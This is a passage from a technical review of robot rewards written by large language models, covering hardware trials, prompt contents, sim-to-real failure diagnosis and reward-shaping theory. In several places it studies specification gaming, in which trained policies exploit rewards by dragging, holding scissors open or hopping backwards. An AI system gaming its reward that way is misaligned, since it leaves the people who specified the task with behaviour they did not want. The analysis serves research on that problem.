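The hardware test used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot similar to the Go1, and covered only the trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. The researchers had put that definition in the task description, so the LLM had to turn it into code rather than work it out. They compared ROOT's policy with Unitree's model-predictive controller and with a policy trained on a hand-engineered reward, using seven or eight trials for each.

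The real robot kept the diagonal pattern. Of the three controllers, ROOT's had the most regular stepping rhythm and the most consistent timing between diagonal legs. It also had smoother foot contacts and less abrupt joint motion than Unitree's controller. These measurements are better evidence of the requested behaviour than forward speed would be, because they check the coordination that defines a trot.

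But timing can be perfectly consistent even if one leg in each diagonal pair always lands a twelfth of a stride after the other. A more direct measure is how close together the paired legs land, and on average Unitree's controller did better on it. ROOT's policy also took fewer steps per second than either alternative, which may account for some of its smoothness. The instruction also asked for steady forward velocity, but the hardware measurements do not include it.

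Sadikoglu and colleagues did not run policies from other LLM-based methods on the robot, so only simulation results support the claim that ROOT captures intentions better than those methods. In simulation, people preferred ROOT's behaviour in 51% to 63% of pairwise comparisons, depending on the gait.

Their results also suggest that video models can be unreliable judges. A panel of three other video models gave 3.94 out of 5 to the simulated trot from LAPP, a method that learns from an LLM's preferences. The same trot scored 0% on the simulator's own measurements. That score multiplies survival, speed, coordination and smoothness, so failure on any one of them brings it to zero. Li and colleagues describe a similar weakness in robot manipulation. On a benchmark called FailBench, the best of thirteen detectors based on vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging whether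 an attempt had worked, where guessing would score 0.5.

### When the model writes the training conditions

Some systems give the LLM control over what the robot practises, in addition to or instead of the reward. CurricuLLM has an LLM design a sequence of training tasks, and Eurekaverse has one write the simulated environments. Researchers can judge these tasks and environments only after training policies on them. According to Li and colleagues, a full Eurekaverse run costs about 15 US dollars for the language model and takes 24 hours on eight graphics cards. They also note that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation works on the real robot.

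*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) did measure it, but it is a borderline case because the model writes no reward for training a policy. A coding agent, an LLM that can write and run software, builds a simulation of a robot's workspace from a photograph. It then invents practice tasks, writes a success check for each, and improves a library of robot control code until more checks pass. People supply the basic interface to the robot, a library of object shapes and the rules the agent works under.

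The model writes the checks, which serve much the same purpose as a fitness function, so a person doesn't have to define success for every task. However, the same error about what a task requires could then appear in both the code and the check. Varying the tasks makes it harder for the code to rely on one peculiarity of the simulator, but it would not correct that kind of error.

SimEX then moves to the real robot. After each attempt, the agent runs the same program in simulation and compares the two results. If they differ in a way that matters, the agent changes the simulator until the simulated attempt behaves like the real one. It tests several possible repairs in the corrected simulation before choosing what to try next on the robot.

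Language to Rewards starts each plan from the robot's real state but leaves the simulated physics unchanged. SimEX also corrects the physics, but only between attempts. In the friction example, an agent that saw the box fail to move could increase the simulated friction and discover that it needed a stronger push.

With ten minutes of robot time per task, SimEX succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials across towel folding, barcode scanning and plate handling. The strongest alternative succeeded in three, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The agent had already used real attempts to repair its code, so this was not zero-shot transfer. The result shows that an agent can make good use of an inaccurate simulator when it can also make corrections from real attempts, but not that success checks written in advance would have been enough.

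### The deployments side by side

The table includes AURA and HARBOR, whose hardware results appeared in the earlier discussion of randomization. Of the six entries in the table, only Text2Touch compares LLM-written and human-written rewards on a real robot while keeping the rest of the training method fixed.

| System and robot | What the model wrote | What people supplied | Real trials | Hardware result | Failures and missing evidence |
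|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards (Yu and colleagues), mobile arm | Targets and weights for standard reward terms | The terms, the controller and a rule for steady motion and gripping | No count | Pushed and grasped objects | No success rate; the planner's fastest motions exceeded what hardware could do |
| Text2Touch (Field and colleagues), four-fingered hand | Whole reward | Success bonus, failure penalty, sequence of targets, training method | Ten objects in six conditions; no count of repeats | 1.18 to 1.37 rotations, against 0.99 for the human reward | Each LLM reward trailed in two or three conditions |
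| AURA, small humanoid | Reward, randomization, training stages and settings | Request and assessments of trained policies | No count | Walked outdoors at 0.18 m/s | No human-designed policy on the same robot |
| HARBOR, robot arms and a hand | Task, reward, randomization | Recorded robot motions and feedback | 10 per policy | 0% to 90% success | Policies from one simulator mostly failed |
| ROOT (Sadikoglu and colleagues), Unitree Go2 | Whole reward | Definition of a trot, training settings | 7 or 8 per controller | Regular diagonal trot | Unitree's controller timed diagonal legs closer to the ideal |
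| SimEX (Hu and colleagues), robot arm workstation | Control code, practice tasks, success checks, simulator corrections; no training reward | Robot interface, object shapes, working rules | 30 | 26 successes, against 3 for the best alternative | Needed real attempts before the final test |

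## How much of the intended behaviour did people supply?

DrEureka requires a prompt as well as a simulation, although Ma and colleagues write that it "requires only the physics simulation for the target task". The prompts they wrote contain a good deal of engineering advice. If a robot runs well because someone told GPT-4 how high the robot should hold its torso, the success is partly evidence of that person's understanding of running.

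### From the prompts to the reward terms

Each task had one prompt that combined the goal with the safety instruction. The table pairs what people asked for with what GPT-4 wrote. The last column shows whether human engineers' existing reward for the same task has a similar term.

| Task | What the prompt requested | What GPT-4 wrote | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Exactly 2 m/s in a fixed direction | Speed factor | Yes |
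| | Torso near 0.34 m | Height factor | Yes |
| | Orientation "perpendicular to gravity" | Orientation factor | Yes |
| | Legs clear of their joint limits | Joint-limit factor | Yes |
| | Minimal "action rate", smooth legs | Factor for small changes in command | Yes |
| Cube | Positive spin, around 0.25 rad/s, faster allowed | Spin term that levels off | Yes, capped at 0.25 |
| | Almost no sideways or vertical movement | Penalty on the cube's velocity | Yes |
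| | No dropping | Penalty of 5 | Yes, 10 |
| | Fingers near their initial position | Penalty on deviation | Yes |
| | Smooth and steady policy | No term of its own | Torque and work penalties come closest |
| Ball | Balance on top of the ball | Feet close to the top of the ball | None existed |
| | Height of at least twice the ball's radius | Height term with that threshold | None existed |
| | Penalties for jittery commands | Penalty on changes in command | None existed |
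| | Penalties for fast commands that may burn out the motors | Penalty on large commands | None existed |
| | A weight near 0.00001 on torque, if used | No torque term | None existed |

For running, GPT-4 turned every request in the prompt into a factor in the reward and added no others. The human-written reward has twelve terms, and the prompt covers five of them. GPT-4 wrote those five but none of the other seven, which include penalties on collisions, torque and joint acceleration. For the cube task, the human-written reward has six terms, and the prompt clearly describes four. GPT-4 again wrote those four but left out the other two, torque and mechanical work.

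Experts had therefore included nine terms that the prompts did not specify, and GPT-4 included none of them. Some may have been unnecessary. For example, a robot that must keep up its speed in a fixed direction already loses reward if it veers, so it may not need a separate term for turning. Only the final rewards are public for these two tasks, so the search may also have produced a reward with a torque penalty and then dropped it for one that made the robot faster.

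The overlap doesn't prove that Ma and colleagues took their prompts from the human-written rewards, since any experienced engineer might worry about the same things. Either way, people who knew how these robots fail had identified the requirements before GPT-4 wrote any code. Some of their requests even specify the reward. In the cube prompt, for example, they request a penalty for fingers that stray from their initial position, which left GPT-4 to choose only a formula and a weight.

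The ball task had no earlier reward to draw on, and its prompt is more general. In it, the researchers asked GPT-4 to put safety, robustness and feasibility ahead of performance. They mentioned motor wear, which people often leave unsaid, and they also anticipated a coding mistake. The simulator's torque values are large, so a torque penalty with an ordinary weight could outweigh the rest of the reward. GPT-4 avoided this problem by penalising large commands instead.

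DrEureka's prompt for the ball-balancing task doesn't mention the robot's feet, so GPT-4 must have supplied the idea that balancing means keeping them near the top of the ball. This is the clearest case in the paper of GPT-4 adding something unstated to a reward, although the value of the term it wrote barely changes as the feet slide away from the top.

### Scores and physical facts

People also wrote the three fitness functions that decide which reward the search keeps. The functions measure speed for running, capped spin for the cube and how long the episode lasts for the ball. The cube's target of 0.25 rad/s appears in both its prompt and its score. The ball score measures balance only because the simulator has a rule that ends the episode, presumably when the robot falls off, and people wrote that rule too.

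The randomization prompts contain facts about the real objects. Ma and colleagues weighed the cube and gave GPT-4 its mass, 0.046 kg. RAPP limited the mass to between 0.01 and 1 kg, and GPT-4 chose 0.04 to 0.05 kg, about 1% of the permitted range. For hand friction, for which it had no measurement, it used 45% of the permitted range. If GPT-4 had used the middle half of the mass range instead, the simulated cubes would have weighed about 0.26 to 0.75 kg, at least five times as much as the real one.

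RAPP also changed the search ranges less for the cube than for the Go1, where it cut the range for the centre of mass a hundredfold. For the cube, people set the centre-of-mass range at 1 centimetre either way, and RAPP left it unchanged, along with the ranges they had set for the cube's mass and the hand's friction and joint stiffness. So for the cube, people supplied some of the sense of scale that GPT-4 had lacked on the Go1.

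The yoga-ball prompt included a warning that the real ball, unlike the simulated one, was "hollow, bouncy, and deformable". GPT-4 repeated those words when explaining its ranges. This shows that it used the warning, but not whether it would have noticed the difference without it.

### What GPT-4 added

GPT-4 turned loose phrases into exact quantities. For example, it interpreted "perpendicular to gravity", an odd way to describe a level robot, as a gravity vector of (0, 0, −1) in the robot's own frame. This requires understanding both the phrase and the simulator's variables.

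GPT-4 also chose the formulas, guided in part by the standard prompt for revising rewards. That prompt includes advice to use exponentials to keep values in a fixed range and to give each transformed term its own adjustable scale, which probably explains why so many of the terms are exponentials. GPT-4 seems to have multiplied the running terms together without being prompted to, because the published prompts don't suggest it.

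Apart from the hint about torque, the prompts give no specific weights. GPT-4's weights for the cube differ from the human engineers' even where the ideas match. For example, its coefficient on the cube's velocity is 3, compared with 0.3 in the human-written reward, so GPT-4 evidently did not just copy the published numbers.

GPT-4 could also revise a reward against the advice in its prompt. The ball prompt says to use small weights for regularization terms, which here penalize rough control. GPT-4 raised the weight on the penalty for jerky commands fivefold in one revision, and the final reward doubles it again. After the first increase alone, this penalty cancelled nearly a third of the positive reward by the end of training. The simulated robot balanced for longer, so going against the advice was probably right.

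This is useful work, although on the real Go1 almost all the extra speed appeared only when GPT-4 also chose the randomization ranges.

### Templates and named variables

In Language to Rewards, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a form to fill in. The form for a four-legged robot has blanks for the torso's height and tilt, and optional ones for how high each foot lifts, how often it steps and when it steps relative to the others. The accompanying rules give the torso's height as about 0.3 m when the robot stands on four feet and 0.65 m when it stands upright on two, so GPT-4 doesn't need to work out the height when a user asks the robot to stand up like a human.

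The form for a robot hand begins by specifying what the palm should move close to. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 without the forms. When they asked it to open a drawer, it often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for bringing the hand to the handle. It could still have used a ready-made term for the distance between the palm and the handle, so the missing part was the requirement that the palm move close to the handle. But this test also removed the step in which GPT-4 describes the motion in words before writing code, which may have contributed to the failures.

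GPT-4 did have to fill some gaps in what users said. In one task, the user says it is early morning and asks the robot to head towards the sun. The form offers four compass directions, and GPT-4 has to use the fact that the sun rises in the east to pick one. This requires common sense about what a request means, but writing a reward also requires common sense about how a movement can go wrong.

Text2Touch has no such form, but much of the human knowledge is in the environment code. Before any reward runs, that code counts how many fingertips are in contact, how many touch the object at an acceptable angle and how many contacts involve other parts of the hand. The human-written reward uses all three counts. One reward that DeepSeek-R1 wrote during the search uses the first and third: it favours contact with two fingertips and penalises contact with the rest of the hand. People had already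 written the code that measures contact, so DeepSeek-R1's contribution was to pick those two counts from more than 70 variables and set their weight in the reward.

Field and colleagues also tried several descriptions of the task and found that simpler ones were unclear, while very detailed ones introduced human biases. The version they chose specifies a target position and orientation for an object and requires the fingers to let go and regrasp along the way, so it gives the models a method as well as a goal.

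### Translation or common sense?

One explanation for these results is that people state what they want and what could go wrong, and the LLM translates this into working code with reasonable weights. The close match between DrEureka's prompts and its rewards fits this explanation well. If it is right, a successful transfer shows that the stated requirements were good and that the model expressed them well enough. A requirement that nobody mentioned would probably be missing from the reward.

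The other explanation is that the model has also learned what people usually want from a robot, and would have included much of this without being told. Results from a detailed prompt can't rule that out, because a complete list of requirements leaves little reason to add to it. The absence of extra terms in DrEureka's running reward therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 could only write terms it was asked for.

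The test without the safety instruction partly supports each explanation. GPT-4 still penalised abrupt commands, even though the prompt no longer asked it to, and it added a penalty on the body's rotation that the full prompt had not produced. But it left out the requirements for torso height, level posture and joint limits, and the robot fell at the start of the track. A rotation penalty is a poor substitute for a level posture requirement because a robot can hold a steady tilt without rotating.

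But that test removed everything at once, including the sentence saying that the policy would run on a real robot, so GPT-4 had no reason to account for hardware. The search also chose the final reward by simulated speed, so it may have discarded rewards that produced better posture.

A better experiment would withhold one requirement at a time and keep the rest of the prompt, including the sentence about the real robot. Let $s$ be the share of trained policies that meet the requirement when the prompt states it, and $w$ the share when the prompt omits it. Some policies will meet it by accident, so researchers should also delete the corresponding term from a finished reward, retrain, and call the resulting share $d$. The fraction of the requirement's effect that the model restores is then

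$$\rho=\frac{w-d}{s-d}$$

Suppose 90% of policies hold the torso at the right height when the prompt asks for it ($s$), and 10% do when the height term is deleted from the reward ($d$). If 20% do when the prompt leaves out height, $\rho$ is about 0.13, and most of the term's effect depended on the instruction. If 80% do, $\rho$ is about 0.88, and the instruction added little. When $s$ and $d$ are nearly equal, the term makes little difference and $\rho$ is uninformative.

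The experiment should test separately whether GPT-4 can supply a requirement and whether it can supply the number that goes with it. GPT-4 might write a reward for keeping a running robot's torso up but fail to set the right height for a Go1, which is 0.34 m. One version of the prompt could omit only the number, and another could omit height altogether.

Researchers could run a version of this test with less compute by skipping training. They could generate 16 rewards from the full prompt and 16 from each shortened one, then count how many in each set include the omitted requirement. If about half do, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a model that usually restores a requirement from one that rarely does. This also avoids the search's bias toward speed. It would miss errors such as GPT-4o's orientation term in Text2Touch, which looked right in the code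 but never changed, so the most important cases would still need training and a real robot.

Memory is harder to rule out, because the human-written reward for the Go1 is public and a model that restores its torso-height term may be remembering it. The experiment would therefore be more convincing on a new task whose requirements do not appear in any published reward. None of these three projects withheld requirements one at a time. DrEureka and Language to Rewards both used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and a current model might restore considerably more.

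## How can a hardware failure be traced to the reward, the simulator or the training?

A robot can fall because of a flawed reward, inaccurate simulated physics, noisy or delayed sensors, a policy that never learned the task, or randomization that made the task too hard to learn. Several of these causes produce similar failures on the robot, so tracing a failure usually takes evidence from simulation as well.

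### Signs of each cause

Aljalbout and colleagues pair each source of the reality gap with a typical symptom. The table combines some of these symptoms with signs that appear during training.

| Cause | In simulation | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The reward omits a requirement | Reward is high, but people watching would object to the behaviour | The same objectionable behaviour, or a fall if it relied on faulty physics |
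| Wrong physics | The policy succeeds, but may fail in a different simulator | The same commands produce different motion, such as slipping or overshooting |
| Sensing or delay | The policy succeeds with clean, instant readings | Late, jerky or oscillating motion |
| The policy never learned | Success stays low throughout training | It fails much as it did in simulation |
| Randomization was too hard | The same reward works with narrower ranges | Weak, jerky or over-forceful motion |

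Jerky motion appears in more than one row, and a reward with no smoothness term can also cause it. The Go1 moved jerkily when GPT-4 chose ranges without RAPP's limits. Someone who saw only that motion could easily have blamed the reward, even though the same reward worked with better ranges.

Training records can reveal the cause of some failures before the policy runs on a robot. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, examined rewards that Eureka and a later method, URDP, generated for 20 simulated tasks with robot hands. They found two patterns of failure. In "optimization collapse", reward and success both stay near zero. In "specification gaming", reward climbs while the robot keeps failing. In one example, an LLM wrote a reward for scissors being open, and the policy collected it by holding them slightly open without finishing the task. Of Eureka's rewards,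 21.2% led to collapse and 10.4% to gaming, compared with 12.6% and 4.7% of URDP's.

Both patterns involve low success, so a search that ranks rewards by a good fitness function will discard most rewards that produce them. The dragging Go1 fitted neither pattern, because it scored well on both its reward and its fitness function in simulation. Flawed rewards that reach a robot tend to have flaws that the fitness function doesn't detect.

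To find out whether randomization was too hard, engineers can retrain with the same reward and narrower ranges. They should then test both policies under the same simulated physics, because a policy tested only under mild conditions can score higher without being better. Ma and colleagues warn that their own training curves are not directly comparable, because they trained and scored each policy on its own ranges.

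Engineers can also check the physics without involving the reward. They record the real robot's states and motor commands, send the same commands to the simulator, and measure how far the simulated states depart from the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues call the result the offline replay error:

$$\mathcal{E}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert s_t^{\text{sim}}-s_t^{\text{real}}\big\rVert^2$$

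A large error points to the simulator, but less reliably for legged robots, because the replay sends commands with no policy to correct the motion. If an error doubles every tenth of a second, it grows from 1 mm to about a metre within a second, even when the simulator's physics is nearly right. Replaying short stretches, each restarted from a recorded state, is a fairer test. The recording should also come from the policy that failed, since a simulator that reproduces an upright gait well may still model a hip sliding along the floor inaccurately.

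If the replay in simulation matches the real motion but the policy still fails on the robot, the cause is more likely to be sensing or delay. The simulator is then responding correctly to the commands, so the policy is probably sending commands that don't suit the robot's actual state.

### One fall with two causes

Sometimes there is no single answer to whether the reward or the simulator caused a failure. One example is the speed term, $e^{-(v_x-2)^2/2}$, in the reward that GPT-4 wrote without the safety instruction. The table gives its value at the average speeds of the dragging policy and the upright policy.

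| | Dragging policy | Upright policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.986 (at 1.83 m/s) | 0.956 (at 1.70 m/s) |
| Real track | 0.135 (at 0 m/s) | 0.732 (at 1.21 m/s) |

The same formula scores dragging above upright running in simulation and below it on the real track. The reward left out posture, but this caused a fall only because the simulator made dragging fast. The upright gait would have outscored dragging if the reward had included posture terms, or if dragging had worked as badly in the simulator as it does on a real floor.

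The fitness function also favours dragging in simulation but upright running on the real track, where it gives 0.08 per step for upright running and almost zero for dragging.

The reversal is less certain for the whole reward, which also penalises abrupt commands and body rotation. Ma and colleagues do not report those penalties for either gait. On the real track, the fallen robot would again score higher if the penalties were at least 0.60 per step larger for the upright robot. Since the penalties have a weight of 0.25, the upright robot's command changes and rotation would have to total about 2.4 more than the fallen robot's. That is possible, since a robot lying on the floor barely rotates.

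The table also compares only two policies. Even with accurate physics, training on this reward might have found a third gait that was fast and stable but still unacceptable. Correcting the simulator would have removed one exploit, but the reward would still have lacked a posture requirement.

### Swapping one part at a time

The usual way to separate causes is to change one part of the system and keep the rest fixed. The Go1 trials did this for the reward and the randomization ranges, covering three of the four combinations below. The figures are average speeds on the real track in metres per second.

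| | Human-designed ranges | GPT-4's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 1.32 | Not tested |
| GPT-4's reward | 1.35 | 1.66 |

Switching to GPT-4's reward while keeping the human-designed ranges added 0.03 m/s. Changing the ranges as well added another 0.31 m/s. The new ranges account for nine-tenths of the total gain of 0.34 m/s only if their benefit doesn't depend on the reward.

The untested combination would settle this. Let $x$ be the speed it would have reached. The reward's average contribution, taken over the two sets of ranges, is

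$$\tfrac12\big[(1.35-1.32)+(1.66-x)\big]$$

If $x$ is 1.63, GPT-4's ranges help the two rewards equally, and the reward contributes only 0.03 m/s. If $x$ is 1.32, the ranges do not help the human-written reward, and GPT-4's reward contributes about 0.19 m/s, more than half of the total. The published speeds are compatible with either value.

RAPP set its limits using a policy trained on GPT-4's reward, so GPT-4's ranges may fit the human-written reward less well. This gives some reason to expect a figure below 1.63. A full experiment would test the human-written reward twice, once with GPT-4's existing ranges and once with new ones based on a policy trained on that reward.

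The comparison under human-designed ranges also changes more than the reward. The human-written reward came with a curriculum that gradually raised the target speed, and its policy takes the desired speed as an input. That policy therefore had to learn to run at a range of speeds before Ma and colleagues tested it at 2 m/s, while GPT-4's reward trained policies for 2 m/s alone. Learning the other speeds may have hurt its performance at 2 m/s. Dropping the curriculum would not make the comparison fair, because the human-written reward made little progress in simulation without it. A better test would be to rewrite GPT-4's reward to accept any target speed and train policies with both rewards on the same curriculum.

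How much a reward seems to matter also depends on what it replaces. The robot ran instead of falling when GPT-4's reward replaced the one written without the safety instruction. Replacing the human-written reward hardly changed the robot's speed, which is unsurprising because that reward already discouraged dragging.

The simulator is easier to swap than the reward or the training, since engineers can run a finished policy in a second physics engine without retraining it. If the policy fails there, it probably depends on a quirk of the first engine. Success is weaker evidence that the simulator is not at fault, because both engines may share an error, such as treating a soft ball as rigid.

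### When a change of physics changes the best behaviour

A reward can favour one gait in simulation and another on the robot, as the Go1's did. Theory gives conditions under which this cannot happen, and the oldest result concerns hints added to a reward to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards of the form

$$G(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

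where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\Phi$, the potential, is any function of the state. Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential except the starting one appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (This assumes that $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. If runs can end early, the potential must be zero at the end.) Every policy that starts from the same state receives the same total, whatever it does and whatever the physics. The extra reward therefore cannot change which policy is best, either in simulation or on the robot.

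Ng and colleagues also proved that a change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment unless it only adds these terms or multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant. Other changes may still be harmless for a particular robot, if engineers know enough about its physics to rule out such environments.

Potential-based shaping helps to separate reward faults from training faults, because a badly chosen potential can slow learning but cannot make the wrong behaviour optimal. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based term has the same effect as starting from different estimates of how good each action is. DrEureka used a different kind of algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly, so Wiewiora's result is only a guide there.

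The scissors reward shows what can go wrong when a reward is not potential-based. It gave reward at every step the scissors were open, so holding them slightly open kept adding reward. A potential-based reward would add reward for opening them further, subtract it again when they closed, and add nothing while they were held still.

A reward term meant to rule out a high-scoring but unwanted gait has to change which gait scores highest. The Go1's posture requirement therefore could not have been a potential based on torso height. Such a potential would add the same total to every gait, so dragging would still have scored highest in simulation.

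A reward can also absorb part of the simulator. Suppose someone writes the same potential term using the simulator's prediction of the next state, $f(s,a)$, instead of the state the robot actually reaches. In simulation, nothing changes. Under real physics, each step leaves a remainder of

$$\gamma\big[\Phi(f(s,a))-\Phi(s')\big]$$

These remainders do not cancel, so the term can now change which policy is best.

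Fu, Luo and Levine studied this problem for rewards that an algorithm infers from demonstrations. They call an inferred reward disentangled from the dynamics if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward under every version of the physics being considered. They show that this holds for any physics if three conditions are met. Both rewards must depend only on the state. In one environment, the two rewards must agree on how much better or worse each action is than the alternatives. Any two states in that environment must also be linked by a chain in which neighbouring states can both be reached in one step from some common state.

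LLM-written rewards will rarely meet these conditions. Both of GPT-4's Go1 rewards depend on the commands as well as the state, and so do things people care about, such as motor wear. The speed term depends only on the state, but it still favoured dragging because it did not match what people wanted even in simulation. The theorem extends a correct reward from one environment to others, but it cannot add a missing requirement. It also describes the best policy after retraining under the new physics, whereas zero-shot transfer keeps the old policy.

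Even with a complete reward, some loss on hardware is normal, for a statistical reason that Muratore and co-authors call simulation optimisation bias. Suppose training draws $n$ versions of the physics at random and picks the policy $p$ with the highest average score on them, $\hat J_n(p)$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_p \hat J_n(p)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat J_n(p)\big]$$

The right side is the highest average score that any single policy gets over all versions of the physics. That policy is a candidate in every draw, so the winner of a draw scores at least as high as that policy does on the same draw, and sometimes higher because the winner happens to suit the versions drawn.

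In a made-up example, an upright gait scores 0.7 under any physics. A dragging gait scores 1 under half of the possible versions of the physics and 0 under the rest, so it averages 0.5.

| Versions drawn for training | Chosen gait's average score in training | Its average score on a new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

When training uses only one version of the simulated physics, it produces a dragging gait half the time, whenever that version happens to favour dragging. The reward describes the task correctly and the simulator is right on average, yet the chosen gait does worse on new physics than in training. Training on more versions makes the mistake rarer and shrinks this gap.

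A moderate transfer gap is therefore weak evidence against a reward. The argument implies a drop in performance on the robot only if the real physics resembles another draw from the same distribution. If the simulator leaves something out, as it did with the softness of the yoga ball, the inequality can't be used to estimate the size of the gap.

### Scoring real attempts without training a policy

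The most direct way to test a reward on its own is to apply it to recordings of a real robot, and *Causal Reward World Models* includes such a test. For the paper's main simulated experiments, Yang and colleagues did 4,200 training runs on 14 tasks, varying the weights on the reward's terms to estimate which ones influence success. They put the resulting causal graph in an LLM's prompt and told the LLM to leave out any term with no path to success. The LLM then wrote each reward without feedback from training.

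For the real-world test, people operated a CASBOT W1 robot by remote control. They recorded 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, which gives 625 pairs of one success and one failure per task. Yang and colleagues calculated each attempt's average reward per unit of time, $\bar R(\tau)$, and measured how often the success scored higher:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\big[\bar R(\tau_{\text{success}})>\bar R(\tau_{\text{failure}})\big]$$

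Guessing would give 50%. The same LLM wrote the comparison rewards from the task description and the simulator's code, without the graph.

| Task | LLM alone | LLM with the causal graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 62.5% | 99.6% |
| Lift a pot | 47.9% | 95.3% |
| Open scissors | 51.3% | 94.5% |
| Average | 53.9% | 96.5% |

None of the six task figures matches a whole number of pairs out of 625, so they may be averages over several generated rewards. If so, individual rewards could be better or worse than these averages.

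The test rules out most other possible causes because it involved no policy trained on these rewards, no simulated motion and no choice of randomization ranges. If a reward does not distinguish a lifted pot from a dropped one, better physics or longer training will not fix it. Errors in measuring the objects' positions could still lower a reward's score, but both sets of rewards were tested on the same recordings.

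Simulation results support the ranking for at least one task. Policies trained on the unaided LLM's rewards almost never lifted the pot, while those trained with the causal graph succeeded 87% of the time. Yang and colleagues did not score rewards from Eureka, URDP or human engineers on the real recordings, so the test does not show how the graph compares with them.

Their evidence supports the claim that the rewards can rank finished attempts by a human operator, which is narrower than their conclusion that the rewards remain valid on physical hardware. A reward given only at the moment of success would score perfectly on this test, yet a policy might never learn from it because early attempts would receive no reward. The test also depends on how people labelled the recordings. If they counted every lifted pot as a success, a reward could score perfectly while ignoring how hard the robot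 squeezed the handles.

Recordings of human operators are also unlikely to contain the strange behaviour that training produces. The speed term that led the Go1 to drag itself would distinguish runs from falls very well in real recordings, because any steady forward speed below 4 m/s earns more than lying still. The problem would show up only if the recordings included simulated runs by policies trained on the reward and people labelled the dragging gait as a failure, because the speed term would then score failed runs above successful ones.

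## Can a reward transfer to the robot and still encode the wrong behaviour?

Suppose engineers train a simulated robot arm to scratch a patient's itch. They reward it for reaching the right spot quickly but include no term for how hard it presses. The arm learns to arrive fast and press hard, because slowing down would reduce its reward. This behaviour doesn't depend on an error in the simulator, so a real arm can do the same to a patient. If it does, the transfer gap is zero and the specification gap accounts for the whole shortfall.

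Some notation helps to separate the mistakes that a move to hardware can remove from those it can't. Call one run of the robot $\tau$, and let $\Omega_M$ and $\Omega_{M^*}$ be the sets of runs that are possible in the simulator and on the real robot. If the simulator produces a run that scores well on the fitness function but that people would reject, then either

$$\tau\in\Omega_M\setminus\Omega_{M^*}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\tau\in\Omega_M\cap\Omega_{M^*}$$

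A run on the left exploits the simulator in a way the real robot cannot repeat. A run on the right is possible both in the simulator and on the robot, so domain randomization and better motor models will, if anything, help the robot reproduce it.

### Four combinations

A policy's behaviour in simulation may or may not be what people wanted, and may or may not transfer to the robot. All four combinations have occurred with robots.

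The trot that Sadikoglu and colleagues transferred to a real Go2 was the gait requested, and the robot reproduced it. HARBOR's box-lifting policy from the MJLab simulator behaved correctly in simulation, according to its success check, but mostly failed on the real robot. The Go1's dragging gait was unwanted and also failed on the track. *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Robust Locomotion using Demonstrations from Trajectory Optimization* (2021) describes a similar problem in legged robots. Policies can do well in simulation by hitting the ground hard, which exploits the contact model, but then perform poorly on the real robot and can damage it.

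Unwanted behaviour can transfer to a real robot, as it did with the two-legged Cassie. *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2019) describes policies that walked well but moved noisily, which the researchers didn't want. They retrained the policies with a reward for low joint acceleration, and the real robot's feet then met the ground much more softly and quietly.

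| | Carries over to the robot | Fails on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended in simulation** | Go2's diagonal trot | HARBOR's box lifting from MJLab |
| **Unintended in simulation** | Cassie's noisy walk | Go1's dragging gait |

A hardware trial scored by the fitness function can show whether a policy transferred, but not whether its reward encoded the intended behaviour. If the score is walking speed, a quiet walk and a noisy one at the same speed get the same result. A fall gives a low score whether the simulated gait was good or bad. It can also hide a mistake in the reward, because the unwanted behaviour may appear on the robot only after engineers correct the physics. Checking for the intended behaviour requires another measurement, such as the timing of the Go2's diagonal legs.

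The example of unwanted behaviour that transferred comes from a human-written reward. The closest case with an LLM-written reward is the Go1's use of extra hip torque after training on the full RAPP ranges. This fault was mild, and the wide ranges probably caused it as much as the reward did. The clearer evidence about LLM-written rewards comes from simulation.

### High scores for hopping backwards

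*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for the kind of reward-search method that Eureka began. All of its experiments are in simulation. The researchers ran six published methods, including Eureka, on 21 tasks with the same software, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except that CARD, which writes one reward at a time, trained only four per search.

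The methods' benchmark scores were surprisingly close. REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidate rewards instead of a single winner, did best overall. The researchers then combined a few simple design choices into two new methods that scored even higher. Two of the researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each one, to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the robot to do the task.

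The worst results for naturalness came from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl. The benchmark comes with a human-written "reference reward", which multiplies terms for posture, moving at about 1 m/s and low control effort. Most of the methods used it as the fitness function to rank their candidates. Nine of the 67 policies exceeded 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Across both tasks, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in every one.

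Reinforcement learning often produces odd movement, so the reward might not have been the cause. To test this, the researchers scripted two policies with no learning. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring learned policies. The reference reward therefore allows these behaviours. It is less clear how rocking in place can satisfy a speed term, but perhaps the forward half of each rock earns reward while the backward half is not penalised.

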